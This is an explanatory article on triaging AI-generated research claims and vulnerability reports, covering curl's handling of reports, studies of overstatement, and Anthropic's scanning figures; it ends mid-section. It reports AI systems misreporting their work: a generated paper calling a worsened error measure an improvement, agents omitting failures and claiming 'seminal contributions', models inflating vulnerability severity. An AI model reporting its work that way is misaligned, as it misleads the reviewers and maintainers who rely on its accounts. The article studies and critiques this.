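# Triage of AI-generated research claims: how to judge them, and why they can sound more important than they are

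## What triage of a research claim decides

Triage of research claims is the quick sorting of reported findings to decide which ones get scarce expert attention, in what order, and which to close without further work. The term comes from medicine, and software security teams have long used it for sorting reports of software flaws. A research claim is a statement that someone has found, proved, measured or built something, along with anything its author says about its importance. AI systems now produce many such claims, including proofs, attacks on ciphers, reports of software flaws and complete scientific papers. The accompanying text is usually fluent and well organized, whether the claim reports a major finding or nothing of value.

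Typically, a journal editor or research manager receives a well-written document, produced by an AI system, that contains a result, a method and a paragraph on why the result is important. The reader has about an hour to decide whether a specialist should spend a month on it. A month is realistic. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took one week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

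The reader can make two mistakes. One is sending an inflated claim to the specialist, who then wastes a month on it. The other is a false dismissal, which means closing a claim that was correct and important. False dismissals are harder to notice because nobody rechecks closed claims.

### Four questions

The decision becomes easier when the reader splits it into four questions.

1. Was the work done? The experiments ran, the code exists, and the numbers in the text came out of those runs.
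2. Is the result correct? This is the claim's validity: whether it is true as stated.
3. Is it new? A result lacks novelty if someone had already published it, or if it follows at once from what people knew.
4. How much does it matter? Significance is the amount by which a true and new result changes what people in the field believe or do.

Each answer needs different evidence. Logs and files show whether the work took place. Rerunning the code or checking the proof helps show whether the result is valid, and searching the literature helps show whether it is new. To judge its significance, the reader needs to know what the field was trying to find out, and the document itself can supply little of that knowledge.

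The answers can differ greatly, as in this invented example. A research agent, an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research with little human direction, trains a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits. It compares two learning rates, 0.0030 and 0.0031, with 200 training runs at each. The learning rate sets how large a correction the network makes at each training step. At the higher rate, the network gets on average four more images right out of 10,000. The agent titles its write-up "A previously unrecognized optimum in neural network training". The logs are complete, anyone can rerun the code, and with so many runs, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Nobody has published this comparison before.

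The claim passes on the work, the correctness of the measurement and the novelty, but it isn't worth a specialist's time. The difference is smaller than the usual gap between two runs at the same setting, and it concerns one network and one set of images. No one would train anything differently after reading it. If the same shift had appeared in large networks of many types, the judgment on significance would change, but the other three judgments would not.

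Real cases are more mixed. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with university researchers in 2024, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote complete machine-learning papers for less than $15 each. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined one of these papers in detail in *The AI Scientist*. The generated paper proposed a change to a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The change split the network into two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail.

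The evidence that the work was done was mixed. The main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, but the paper named a type of processor that the system had not used and had no access to information about. The results were also only partly correct. An error measure fell by 12.8 percent on one dataset but rose on another, and the paper called the rise a 3.3 percent improvement. The explanation was doubtful too: the layer that should have enlarged the input for the local branch in effect left it at its original size, and the researchers suspected that the gain came from a different, well-known mechanism.

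The system had marked its own idea as novel after a literature search. That tells us little, because with the same underlying model, the system judged 49 of its 51 ideas on this topic to be novel. Lu and colleagues did agree that, as far as they knew, researchers had not widely studied the idea. As for significance, the experiments covered only simple two-dimensional shapes. Lu and colleagues put the work at the level of a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it succeeds. A single verdict of "good" or "bad" on the paper would have hidden these separate judgments.

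### How software projects handle vulnerability reports

Software security has an established procedure for this kind of sorting. Someone who finds a serious vulnerability, a weakness in a program that an attacker could exploit, normally reports it privately to the program's maintainers so that they can fix it before attackers learn of it. An ideal report contains a minimal working demonstration, a write-up and an assessment of the impact, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners.

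The maintainers then have to find out whether the flaw exists. At curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, a security team of seven analyses the report, questions the reporter and runs any code that came with it (curl, 2025). This takes from hours to several days and usually occupies more than one team member. They dismiss most reports quickly because they find no security problem. Other reports describe an ordinary bug, which the team moves to the public bug tracker.

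CERT/CC's *Report Validation*, guidance from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, says the analyst should first check whether the report is in scope, because a report that would be out of scope even if true needs no further checking. The analyst should then presume the report is credible and look for reasons to disqualify it, since rejecting a good report does more harm than spending a little extra work on a bad one. The analyst should also judge whether the flaw exists separately from its claimed impact, because a report that wildly inflates the impact may still describe a real flaw. CERT/CC does count such exaggeration against a report's credibility, but not poor grammar.

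Someone must also check whether the flaw is already known. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* puts this check in the first of its five steps, where analysts compare each new report with existing ones to find duplicates.

The next step is to rate the flaw's severity, an estimate of how much harm it could do. The curl project uses four levels. A low-severity flaw is hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited. A critical flaw lets a remote attacker take over a system in a common configuration without a password or any action by the user. In about five years, the project rated only two of about eighty confirmed flaws above medium. It also keeps a list of real defects that it does not treat as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks.

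The maintainers then write and test a fix. curl now does this in public for flaws of low or medium severity. For high and critical ones, it works in private and merges the fix into the public code no more than 48 hours before the release. It publishes an advisory with the release, explaining the flaw and naming the affected versions.

The advisory carries a public identifier, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The MITRE corporation maintains the list, and authorized organizations, including curl, assign numbers for their own products. The number lets everyone refer to the same flaw but does not indicate its severity. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that severity is scored separately. A vendor can also dispute a flaw that already has a number. NIST used to add its own severity score to every entry, but NIST (2026) announced that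 it would no longer do so routinely because submissions had outgrown its capacity. A person who lists twenty CVE numbers has therefore shown at most that twenty flaws exist, not that any of them is dangerous.

Much of this carries over to research. Reproduction tests validity, the duplicate check tests novelty, and the severity rating corresponds to significance. Vulnerability handling doesn't separately check whether the work was done, because a demonstration that works on the maintainer's own machine shows both that it was done and that the claim is valid. Many research claims come with no such demonstration, and a table of measurements from a long experiment can look the same whether or not the experiment took place.

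Severity is also a narrower idea than significance. The curl project does not treat a flaw as a security problem if nobody can practically exploit it on existing hardware. The AES attack would not count as a security problem by that standard, but cryptographers study such attacks because they help to estimate how strong the full cipher is. The owner of a software project must also repair a real flaw, even a minor one, whereas no one has to act on a minor research result.

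### The checking bottleneck

In July 2026, Anthropic predicted that academic cryptography would soon have the same problem as security teams, who were struggling to sort, verify and repair the many software flaws that language models were finding. As models produce more research on their own, the company wrote, human researchers may become the bottleneck in checking results for "technical validity, novelty, and utility". These are the last three of the four questions. Anthropic already knew the answer to the first, whether the work was done, because it had run the experiments itself, but an outside reader who has only the paper has to ask that too.

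The company's experience supports the prediction, but the researchers who checked the AES attack were not cryptographers, and they spent part of their several hundred hours learning the subject. A specialist would probably have been faster. But specialists have little time, so a claim that only they can check quickly still has to wait for them. The delay also depends on the type of claim. The same model found an attack on a shortened version of another cipher, LEA, and that attack runs from start to finish on a desktop computer. Anthropic's researchers could pick a random key and see within hours whether the program recovered it.

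Similar pressure exists outside cryptography. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI systems for every stage of research through June 2026 and concluded that they often produce plausible output faster than they can show it to be correct or meaningful. One of these systems, FARS, ran for 228 hours, or nine and a half days, and produced 100 papers. At an hour each, triage would take one reader two and a half working weeks. If that reader sent only one paper in ten to a specialist, and each took a month to review, the batch would take ten months of specialist time.

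The quality of AI-generated papers has meanwhile changed a great deal. In 2024 Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist's output as "medium-quality" papers. A later version wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' agreement. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which. One of the three papers, on a training method that had failed to bring the hoped-for benefit, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organizers never made the final check, which could still have rejected the successful paper, because the team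 withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

Yamada and colleagues acknowledged that people had picked the three papers from a larger output and that the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, against 32 percent for the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three average submissions would yield about two acceptances. In its own review, the team found none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, and it listed underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well.

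By late 2026 some AI results were among the most important in their fields. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

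For triage, this was the reverse of the learning-rate example. Mathematicians had long agreed that a proof would be significant, so the open question was whether this one was correct. The mathematics writer Kit Yates subtitled the article *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) "Huge news, if true." The proof also bears on the base rate, the share of incoming claims that turn out to be real or important. Judging by the AI Scientist's papers, a reader who skipped every fully AI-written paper in 2024 would have missed little, but doing the same in November 2026 could have meant skipping a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

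## Why AI-written findings sound more important than they are

Even a true result can be overstated, meaning that it is described in stronger or broader terms than the evidence allows. Six causes can lead to overstatement in AI-written findings, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others. Researchers have measured three of them. Models broaden claims when they summarize, they seldom propose that an effect is absent, and polished prose is no longer a sign of a good paper. One small test suggests that models interpret results less reliably than they analyze data. Reporting only the best of many attempts inflates results as a matter of arithmetic, but nobody knows how much AI-generated research this affects. Small experiments suggest that asking a model for impressive text strengthens its wording, though asking for an important result can also lead to better research.

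People overstate their findings too, so a rate of overstatement for AI means little without the rate for people doing the same task. Several of the available studies lack this comparison.

### Polished prose no longer signals quality

Writing a clear, well-organized paper used to take time, so editors could treat good prose as a weak sign that the research was careful too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether they still can. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from three large repositories covering January 2018 to June 2024. To identify papers probably written with a language model's help, they compared the words in each abstract with those in pre-2023 abstracts and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those earlier abstracts. They measured writing complexity by sentence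 length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked which preprints from 2023 onward had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Among papers with no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published. The relationship reversed among papers with signs of AI help, whose writing was also more complex on average. Promotional language showed the same pattern. The researchers also found this reversal in the 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, for which they could use reviewers' scores instead of publication.

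This does not show that AI help makes a paper worse. Authors with weaker results may rely on a model more. The detector also misses heavily edited text, so careless papers are probably overrepresented among those it flags. For triage, fluent, complex prose no longer counts in a claim's favor, but it shouldn't count against the claim either. Many researchers use models to write in a second language, and a rule against polished text would exclude their good work.

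Another result from the same study is less well supported. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that researchers posted 36 to 60 percent more papers after they began using language models, depending on the repository. They dated the start of use to the first month in which the detector flagged one of a researcher's abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out that a month with many papers is more likely to contain a flagged one, so this method tends to date the start of use to an unusually productive month. When they instead flagged abstracts containing the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find", they got almost the same apparent increase. This criticism doesn't affect the comparison of writing and publication, which doesn't depend on when anyone started using a model.

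### Models seldom propose that nothing is there

Science also needs people to propose that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular treatment does nothing. Such a proposal, called a substantive null hypothesis, differs from the "no effect" assumption in an ordinary statistical test, which researchers usually hope to reject.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge AI hypotheses based on their own papers. For each paper, a model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background, and the researchers discarded cases in which this text gave away the paper's own hypothesis. They then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses. Each scientist received five to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their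 own willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and removing careless responses left 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

The human authors proposed a substantive null hypothesis in 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so less often. For 90.6 percent of the papers whose authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

If more than 99 percent of human papers also lack a null hypothesis, the difference between people and models explains only a small part of why AI-written claims tend to announce an effect. The cause of that difference is uncertain. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn from a published literature that overrepresents positive results. They also considered training that rewards models for pleasing users, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. Across 39 million papers, the share without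 any null statement rose after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with AI influence but doesn't establish it.

The further an AI hypothesis departed from the authors' own, the more novel they rated it and the less likely to be true. When deciding what they would pursue, they gave likelihood more than twice as much weight as novelty. A write-up that emphasizes an idea's novelty can therefore leave out how likely it is to be true, which experts care about more. The authors rated only AI hypotheses, so the ratings have no human baseline, and they may have favored ideas that resembled their own.

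AI agents can also inflate negative findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave research agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The agents rejected their hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated. They presented these negative results as substantive findings, although the tests were too weak to rule out a real effect. The original authors graded the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

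### Interpretation is weaker than analysis

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and writes three or four reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts redid the analysis or searched the literature without seeing the code or citations that Kosmos had used.

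| Type of statement | Share that experts found accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Statement from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which interprets results or combines them with the literature | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Sentences about importance are nearly always synthesis, so readers doing triage depend most on the least reliable type of statement. One Kosmos run drew too strong a conclusion from a sound analysis. The agent studied how cooling changed the chemicals in the brains of mice, and its measurements matched an unpublished human analysis almost exactly. It then ruled out the possibility that the changes came from the brain making certain molecules from scratch. The data could not support that conclusion, because they recorded only the amounts of the molecules at a single moment, not how fast the brain was making them.

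The percentages for synthesis work out to 11 accurate statements out of 19, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. An inaccurate statement also isn't necessarily exaggerated. But the experts observed that Kosmos tends to make "excessively strong claims", and Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistical significance with scientific value. They don't give comparable figures for human scientists' reports, so it is unclear whether the gap between analysis and interpretation is smaller in those.

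AI-written findings can sound more important than they are when agents write them up from selective summaries. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in which the agents wrote their papers from summary files produced during the experiments, without going back to the raw logs. The summaries emphasized positive indicators, so the papers left out obvious failures. The coding agent Claude Code also called its work "the first ever paper" in an area or claimed "seminal contributions" whatever the results were. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* attributes this to training that rewards agreeable answers, which is plausible, but the four attempts did not test that explanation.

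### Summaries widen the scope of results

A result always concerns particular people, materials or programs under particular conditions. A summary can lose those limits without getting any number wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading journals by ten models, the newest from early 2025. They looked for three changes:

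- a finding about the participants in a study became a claim about a whole category of people or things;
- a finding in the past tense became a statement in the present tense;
- a description became a recommendation.

One of the original texts reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug effective and safe for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general judgment about safety.

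Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by experts at NEJM Journal Watch, a service that reports research to doctors. The experts' summaries did not contain broad conclusions significantly more often than the articles themselves. For three of the models taken together, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those for the experts. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this does not mean broad conclusions were five times as common.) Experts writing for doctors are a high standard for comparison, and university press offices might do worse.

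Human authors also draw broad conclusions, which can be justified. Of the 200 original abstracts in the study, 54 percent contained one. Among the 100 medical abstracts, the share was 20 percent, but it rose to 65 percent in ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 percent in LLaMA 3.3's. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was 40 percent, and that difference was close to significant. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion.

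These models are now old, and a newer test of a related task found nearly the opposite. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs so that each would hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers made public before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 percent of the original claims and retracted another 7.9 percent. None of the other models retracted more than 1 percent.

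Many of these retreats were corrections. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims, along with GPT-6 Astra's rewrites, against the full papers. The model had tried to address a reviewer's likely concerns and had changed 48 of the claims. Both students judged 28 of the changes justified and 10 unnecessary. The 28 included every change to a claim that both students thought the paper's results contradicted or supported only in a weaker form. There were 20 of these, and they are direct evidence of human overstatement. They don't give a general rate, because the researchers had chosen most of the 58 claims on the basis that the model appeared to have retracted them.

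GPT-6 Astra also added caveats that had no basis in the text. In paragraphs that analyzed results, it added 1.3 of them per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the authors' originals. Both students judged 36 of 60 such caveats from three models to be redundant. Models can produce caveats as easily as polished prose, so a long list of limitations may come from a careful study or from defensive hedging by a model. The reader has to check whether each limitation refers to something specific in the work.

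### Many attempts, one striking report

Suppose a research agent tests 100 foods for a link with a disease, and none has any effect. The agent counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. On average, five foods will pass. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one food passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent.

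The agent now writes a paper about the food with the strongest link and leaves out the other 99. Every number in the paper is correct, and anyone who repeats the calculation on the same data will get the same answer. The error is treating the result as though it came from a single test. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so that each food has to pass at 0.05 percent. Readers can apply this correction only if they know there were 100 tests.

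Public health data make such searches easy. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can pair one of its many measurements with one of many diseases. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a single condition. The number grew from about four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 between January and early October 2024. In 28 of the papers, all about depression, only 13 of the links remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The timing suggests that AI tools contributed to the growth, but it doesn't show which papers a model helped to write. Researchers were selecting their best results long before language models existed, but AI reduces the work each attempt takes.

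The same selection can happen with whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-generated papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. The AI Scientist produces a paper for less than $15, so 20 would cost under $300. Peer review also involves a good deal of luck. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

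Nobody has a good count of how often research agents select results this way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrong numbers in agent-written papers, cites two case studies that point to selective reporting rather than invention.

A large number of attempts weakens some types of claim but not others. A valid attack or proof remains valid however many failures came before it. Anthropic's model generated about a billion tokens (word fragments) while working on AES, and it rejected many ideas along the way. Those failures matter when someone uses the success as evidence of how reliably the system does research.

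### The operator asks for an important result

Anthropic published the prompts from the AES project. In the first runs, the model gave up on the grounds that the cipher was too well studied for anyone to improve on the known attacks. The researcher told it that "the whole point is to find something better than existing approaches". When the model later proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher replied that "we need to find something that worth [sic] publishing", and also told it that the team was not interested in low-hanging fruit.

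The pressure seems to have worked, and without it there might have been no result. Three days after the last message, the model found the main idea for an attack on a version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Anthropic plainly stated that an attacker would need the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. The prompts therefore show what the operator wanted, but they do not show that the request made the write-up overstate the result.

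The danger is greater when a model under the same pressure finds nothing good but still has to produce a paper, because it can meet the request by making its findings sound better than they are. No one has measured how often this happens in real projects, but *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a small test of the writing stage. Two models were given paragraphs that already matched the evidence and were suitably cautious, and were told to make them "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions departed from the evidence, either by adding unsupported numbers or comparisons or by removing words of caution. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, added 54 superlatives. Stricter rules reduced the problem, but both models still removed some of the caution.

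The test used synthetic paragraphs and at least one old model. It also didn't give human editors the same instruction, and an editor asked to make a paragraph compelling might well strengthen it too.

Liao and colleagues varied the request with newer models and also found that the instruction matters. When they asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added unfounded caveats. In a closer comparison, six models softened 3 to 11 percent of the original claims when asked to polish, and 14 to 33 percent when asked for a paragraph that could withstand or answer a reviewer's criticism. Asking for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, also made the models more cautious. The same model can therefore keep or soften an overstated claim depending on the prompt, which readers of the finished paper don't see.

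### Scoring a claim against its own evidence

Whatever the cause of an overstatement, a reader can compare the claim with the evidence in the same document. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automated this comparison for machine-learning papers, using a four-step process that started with 872 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS.

1. Eight language models picked out the sentences in each abstract and introduction that stated the authors' own contributions. A majority vote settled disagreements and left 10,641 claims.
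2. The models searched the rest of the paper for sentences, tables and figures that supported each claim.
3. The models gave each claim a score from 0, for wording that fits the evidence, to 1, for a major exaggeration. They scored it once from the paper alone and again with each peer review as additional context.
4. The researchers used the scores to train smaller models that predict a score for a new claim and give a short reason.

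The researchers tested one of these models by rewording a claim from a published paper while keeping the evidence the same. The paper described how a language model's internal representations of text move toward a central point during training. A version that began with "our observations suggest" and called the movement one of several processes scored 0.1. A version that claimed to "formally prove" the movement scored 0.85, because the paper contained measurements but no proof. In the earlier example of the two learning rates, a sentence reporting four more correct images out of 10,000 should also score close to 0, while the title "A previously unrecognized optimum in neural network training" should score much higher on the same evidence.

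The scores are useful but rough. Two evaluators with doctoral-level training each rated 30 claims. Their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best of the trained models missed the reference score by 0.15 on average, so the difference between a 0.4 and a 0.5 means little. Showing the models the peer reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average, which suggests that they could detect most of the same exaggeration from the paper alone.

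James and colleagues found that claims with higher scores contained more expressions of certainty, such as "will", "fully" and "exactly". They do not report what share of the claims was overstated or compare AI-written papers with human ones. They cite earlier research, including a study of psychology papers from 1970 to 2016, showing that cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" were becoming rarer in academic writing before language models came into use. AI may have accelerated this decline. *SciZoom* (2026) found 1.45 such words per 1,000 in machine-learning abstracts written since language models came into use, compared with 1.88 before, a drop of 22.8 percent.

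A low score doesn't indicate whether a result is important. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a plain title would score as low as the modest sentence about learning rates. A fabricated table could also support its claim perfectly. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection.

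## What the triage of AI-written vulnerability reports has shown

Software maintainers have been judging large numbers of AI-written vulnerability reports since about 2024, and a few have published their findings. In 2025 many of the reports described flaws that did not exist. By the spring of 2026 most described something real, but they often presented an ordinary bug as a vulnerability, or a minor vulnerability as a serious one.

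### From invented flaws to real ones

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published figures on the project's vulnerability reports throughout the period. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, he counted 477 reports to the project's bounty program, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. The team confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4 percent. Even before AI-written reports became common, about five reports in six did not describe a vulnerability. Many studies of AI-written papers lack a human baseline like this.

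When the program closed, Stenberg wrote that the confirmed share had fallen below 5 percent in 2025. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which he estimated that one in 20 or 30 reports was now confirmed. His favorite example arrived in May 2025, from a reporter who claimed to have found a new kind of flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol for fetching web pages. The report included a demonstration, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on it.

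The program paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, which Stenberg thought was why "every report is labeled critical". The team asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned some of them and shamed others in public. Reporters stopped declaring it, and anyone who was banned could open a new account. On February 1, 2026, the project stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled them.

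The curl project returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying rewards. After that, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15 to 16 percent, and reports arrived about twice as fast as in 2025. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

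It is unclear how much ending the rewards contributed to the recovery. Stenberg wrote on February 4 that early data suggested ending them might make little difference. The project also changed platforms twice in two months, and AI models were improving throughout. The similar trend elsewhere suggests that better models mattered more than anything curl did, so a journal that removed a reward for submitting papers could not count on the same recovery.

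The workload was also much larger than the old percentage suggests. By May, the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), add that better reports take longer to assess. The maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg wrote that by November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, although in April he had expected about 50 for the year.

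### Real bugs with inflated labels

In May 2026 someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the AES attack, used it to scan curl's code and sent the project the model's report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which meant only that the model had checked its own work. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the security team examined the five for several hours and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty problems that the model classed as ordinary bugs, and hardly any of those were false alarms.

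Other searches had similar results. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues of varying severity. At the end of the following week, the curl project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

The largest batch came in November from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects after they sign up. A single automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, and the attached files described 23 ordinary bugs as well. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45:

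- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- 3 were not bugs at all;
- 1 was backwards: it described correct code as the flaw and recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner had rated 44 of the findings low and one medium, so these labels were not wildly exaggerated. Its main error was reporting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 36 of the 45 findings, or 80 percent, compared with about 43 percent of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Some of that difference arose because curl had recently started to reject more borderline cases. A few of the 36 might have been accepted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

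A report can describe a bug accurately and still overstate its danger, because the danger depends on how people use the software. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains of models that try strange combinations of options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use the combination. In other cases the problem occurs every time, so any developer who triggered it would notice at once. Curl has almost unlimited combinations like these, so a model can keep producing accurate reports that don't make users any safer.

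Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that AI models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, but that human reporters are too. OSS-Scanner's 11 percent is not far below the 15.4 percent from the bounty years, which supports him. Human reporters also tend to err in the same direction, by overstating problems. When curl decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, some people worried that a researcher might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and so reveal it. Stenberg considered the risk low because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

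### Anthropic's own counts

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the model had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly always from one of six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found 1,587 (90.6 percent) valid and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. They lowered the ratings of the other 493, or 31 percent of the valid findings. As with the research agent Kosmos, the model's findings were more reliable than its judgments about them.

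Some of the 31 percent would appear even if the model had no tendency to exaggerate. Suppose it sometimes rated a flaw one level too high and just as often one level too low. Reviewers who looked only at findings rated high or critical would see many of the overrated flaws but none of the serious flaws it had rated medium. Anthropic did not report how often reviewers raised a rating. Stenberg's remark about understatement is better evidence of a real bias because it covers reports at every level, though it is one maintainer's impression and not a count.

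Anthropic (2026) keeps running totals on a public dashboard, which by November 2 also included findings from other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
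| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, so 37,966 is not a count of vulnerabilities. The firms judged 6,009 findings real, or 94.2 percent of those they reviewed, which Anthropic calls the true-positive rate. This rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that had no outside review, because the program prioritizes the findings that look most serious. It also doesn't show an improvement on May's 90.6 percent, because that figure covered only findings the model had rated high or critical.

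The rate also depends on a generous definition of "true positive", which includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers may leave a bug unfixed, for example, because the affected code rarely runs or because the problem is outside the project's threat model (its statement of which attacks the software should withstand). Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because maintainers give theirs only later. It calls the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to accumulate.

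The success rate of the OSS-Scanner batch depends heavily on what counts as a success. Of the 45 findings in the email, 41 (91 percent) pointed to a real problem in curl, but only five (11 percent) were vulnerabilities. Anthropic's high rates and Stenberg's low ones can therefore both be accurate, and readers need to know what each rate measures.

Duplicates also inflated the dashboard's counts. Three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, fell from October to November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to duplicate the company's other findings, and that the company had also stopped counting some findings it had withdrawn.

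### The dispute over the figures

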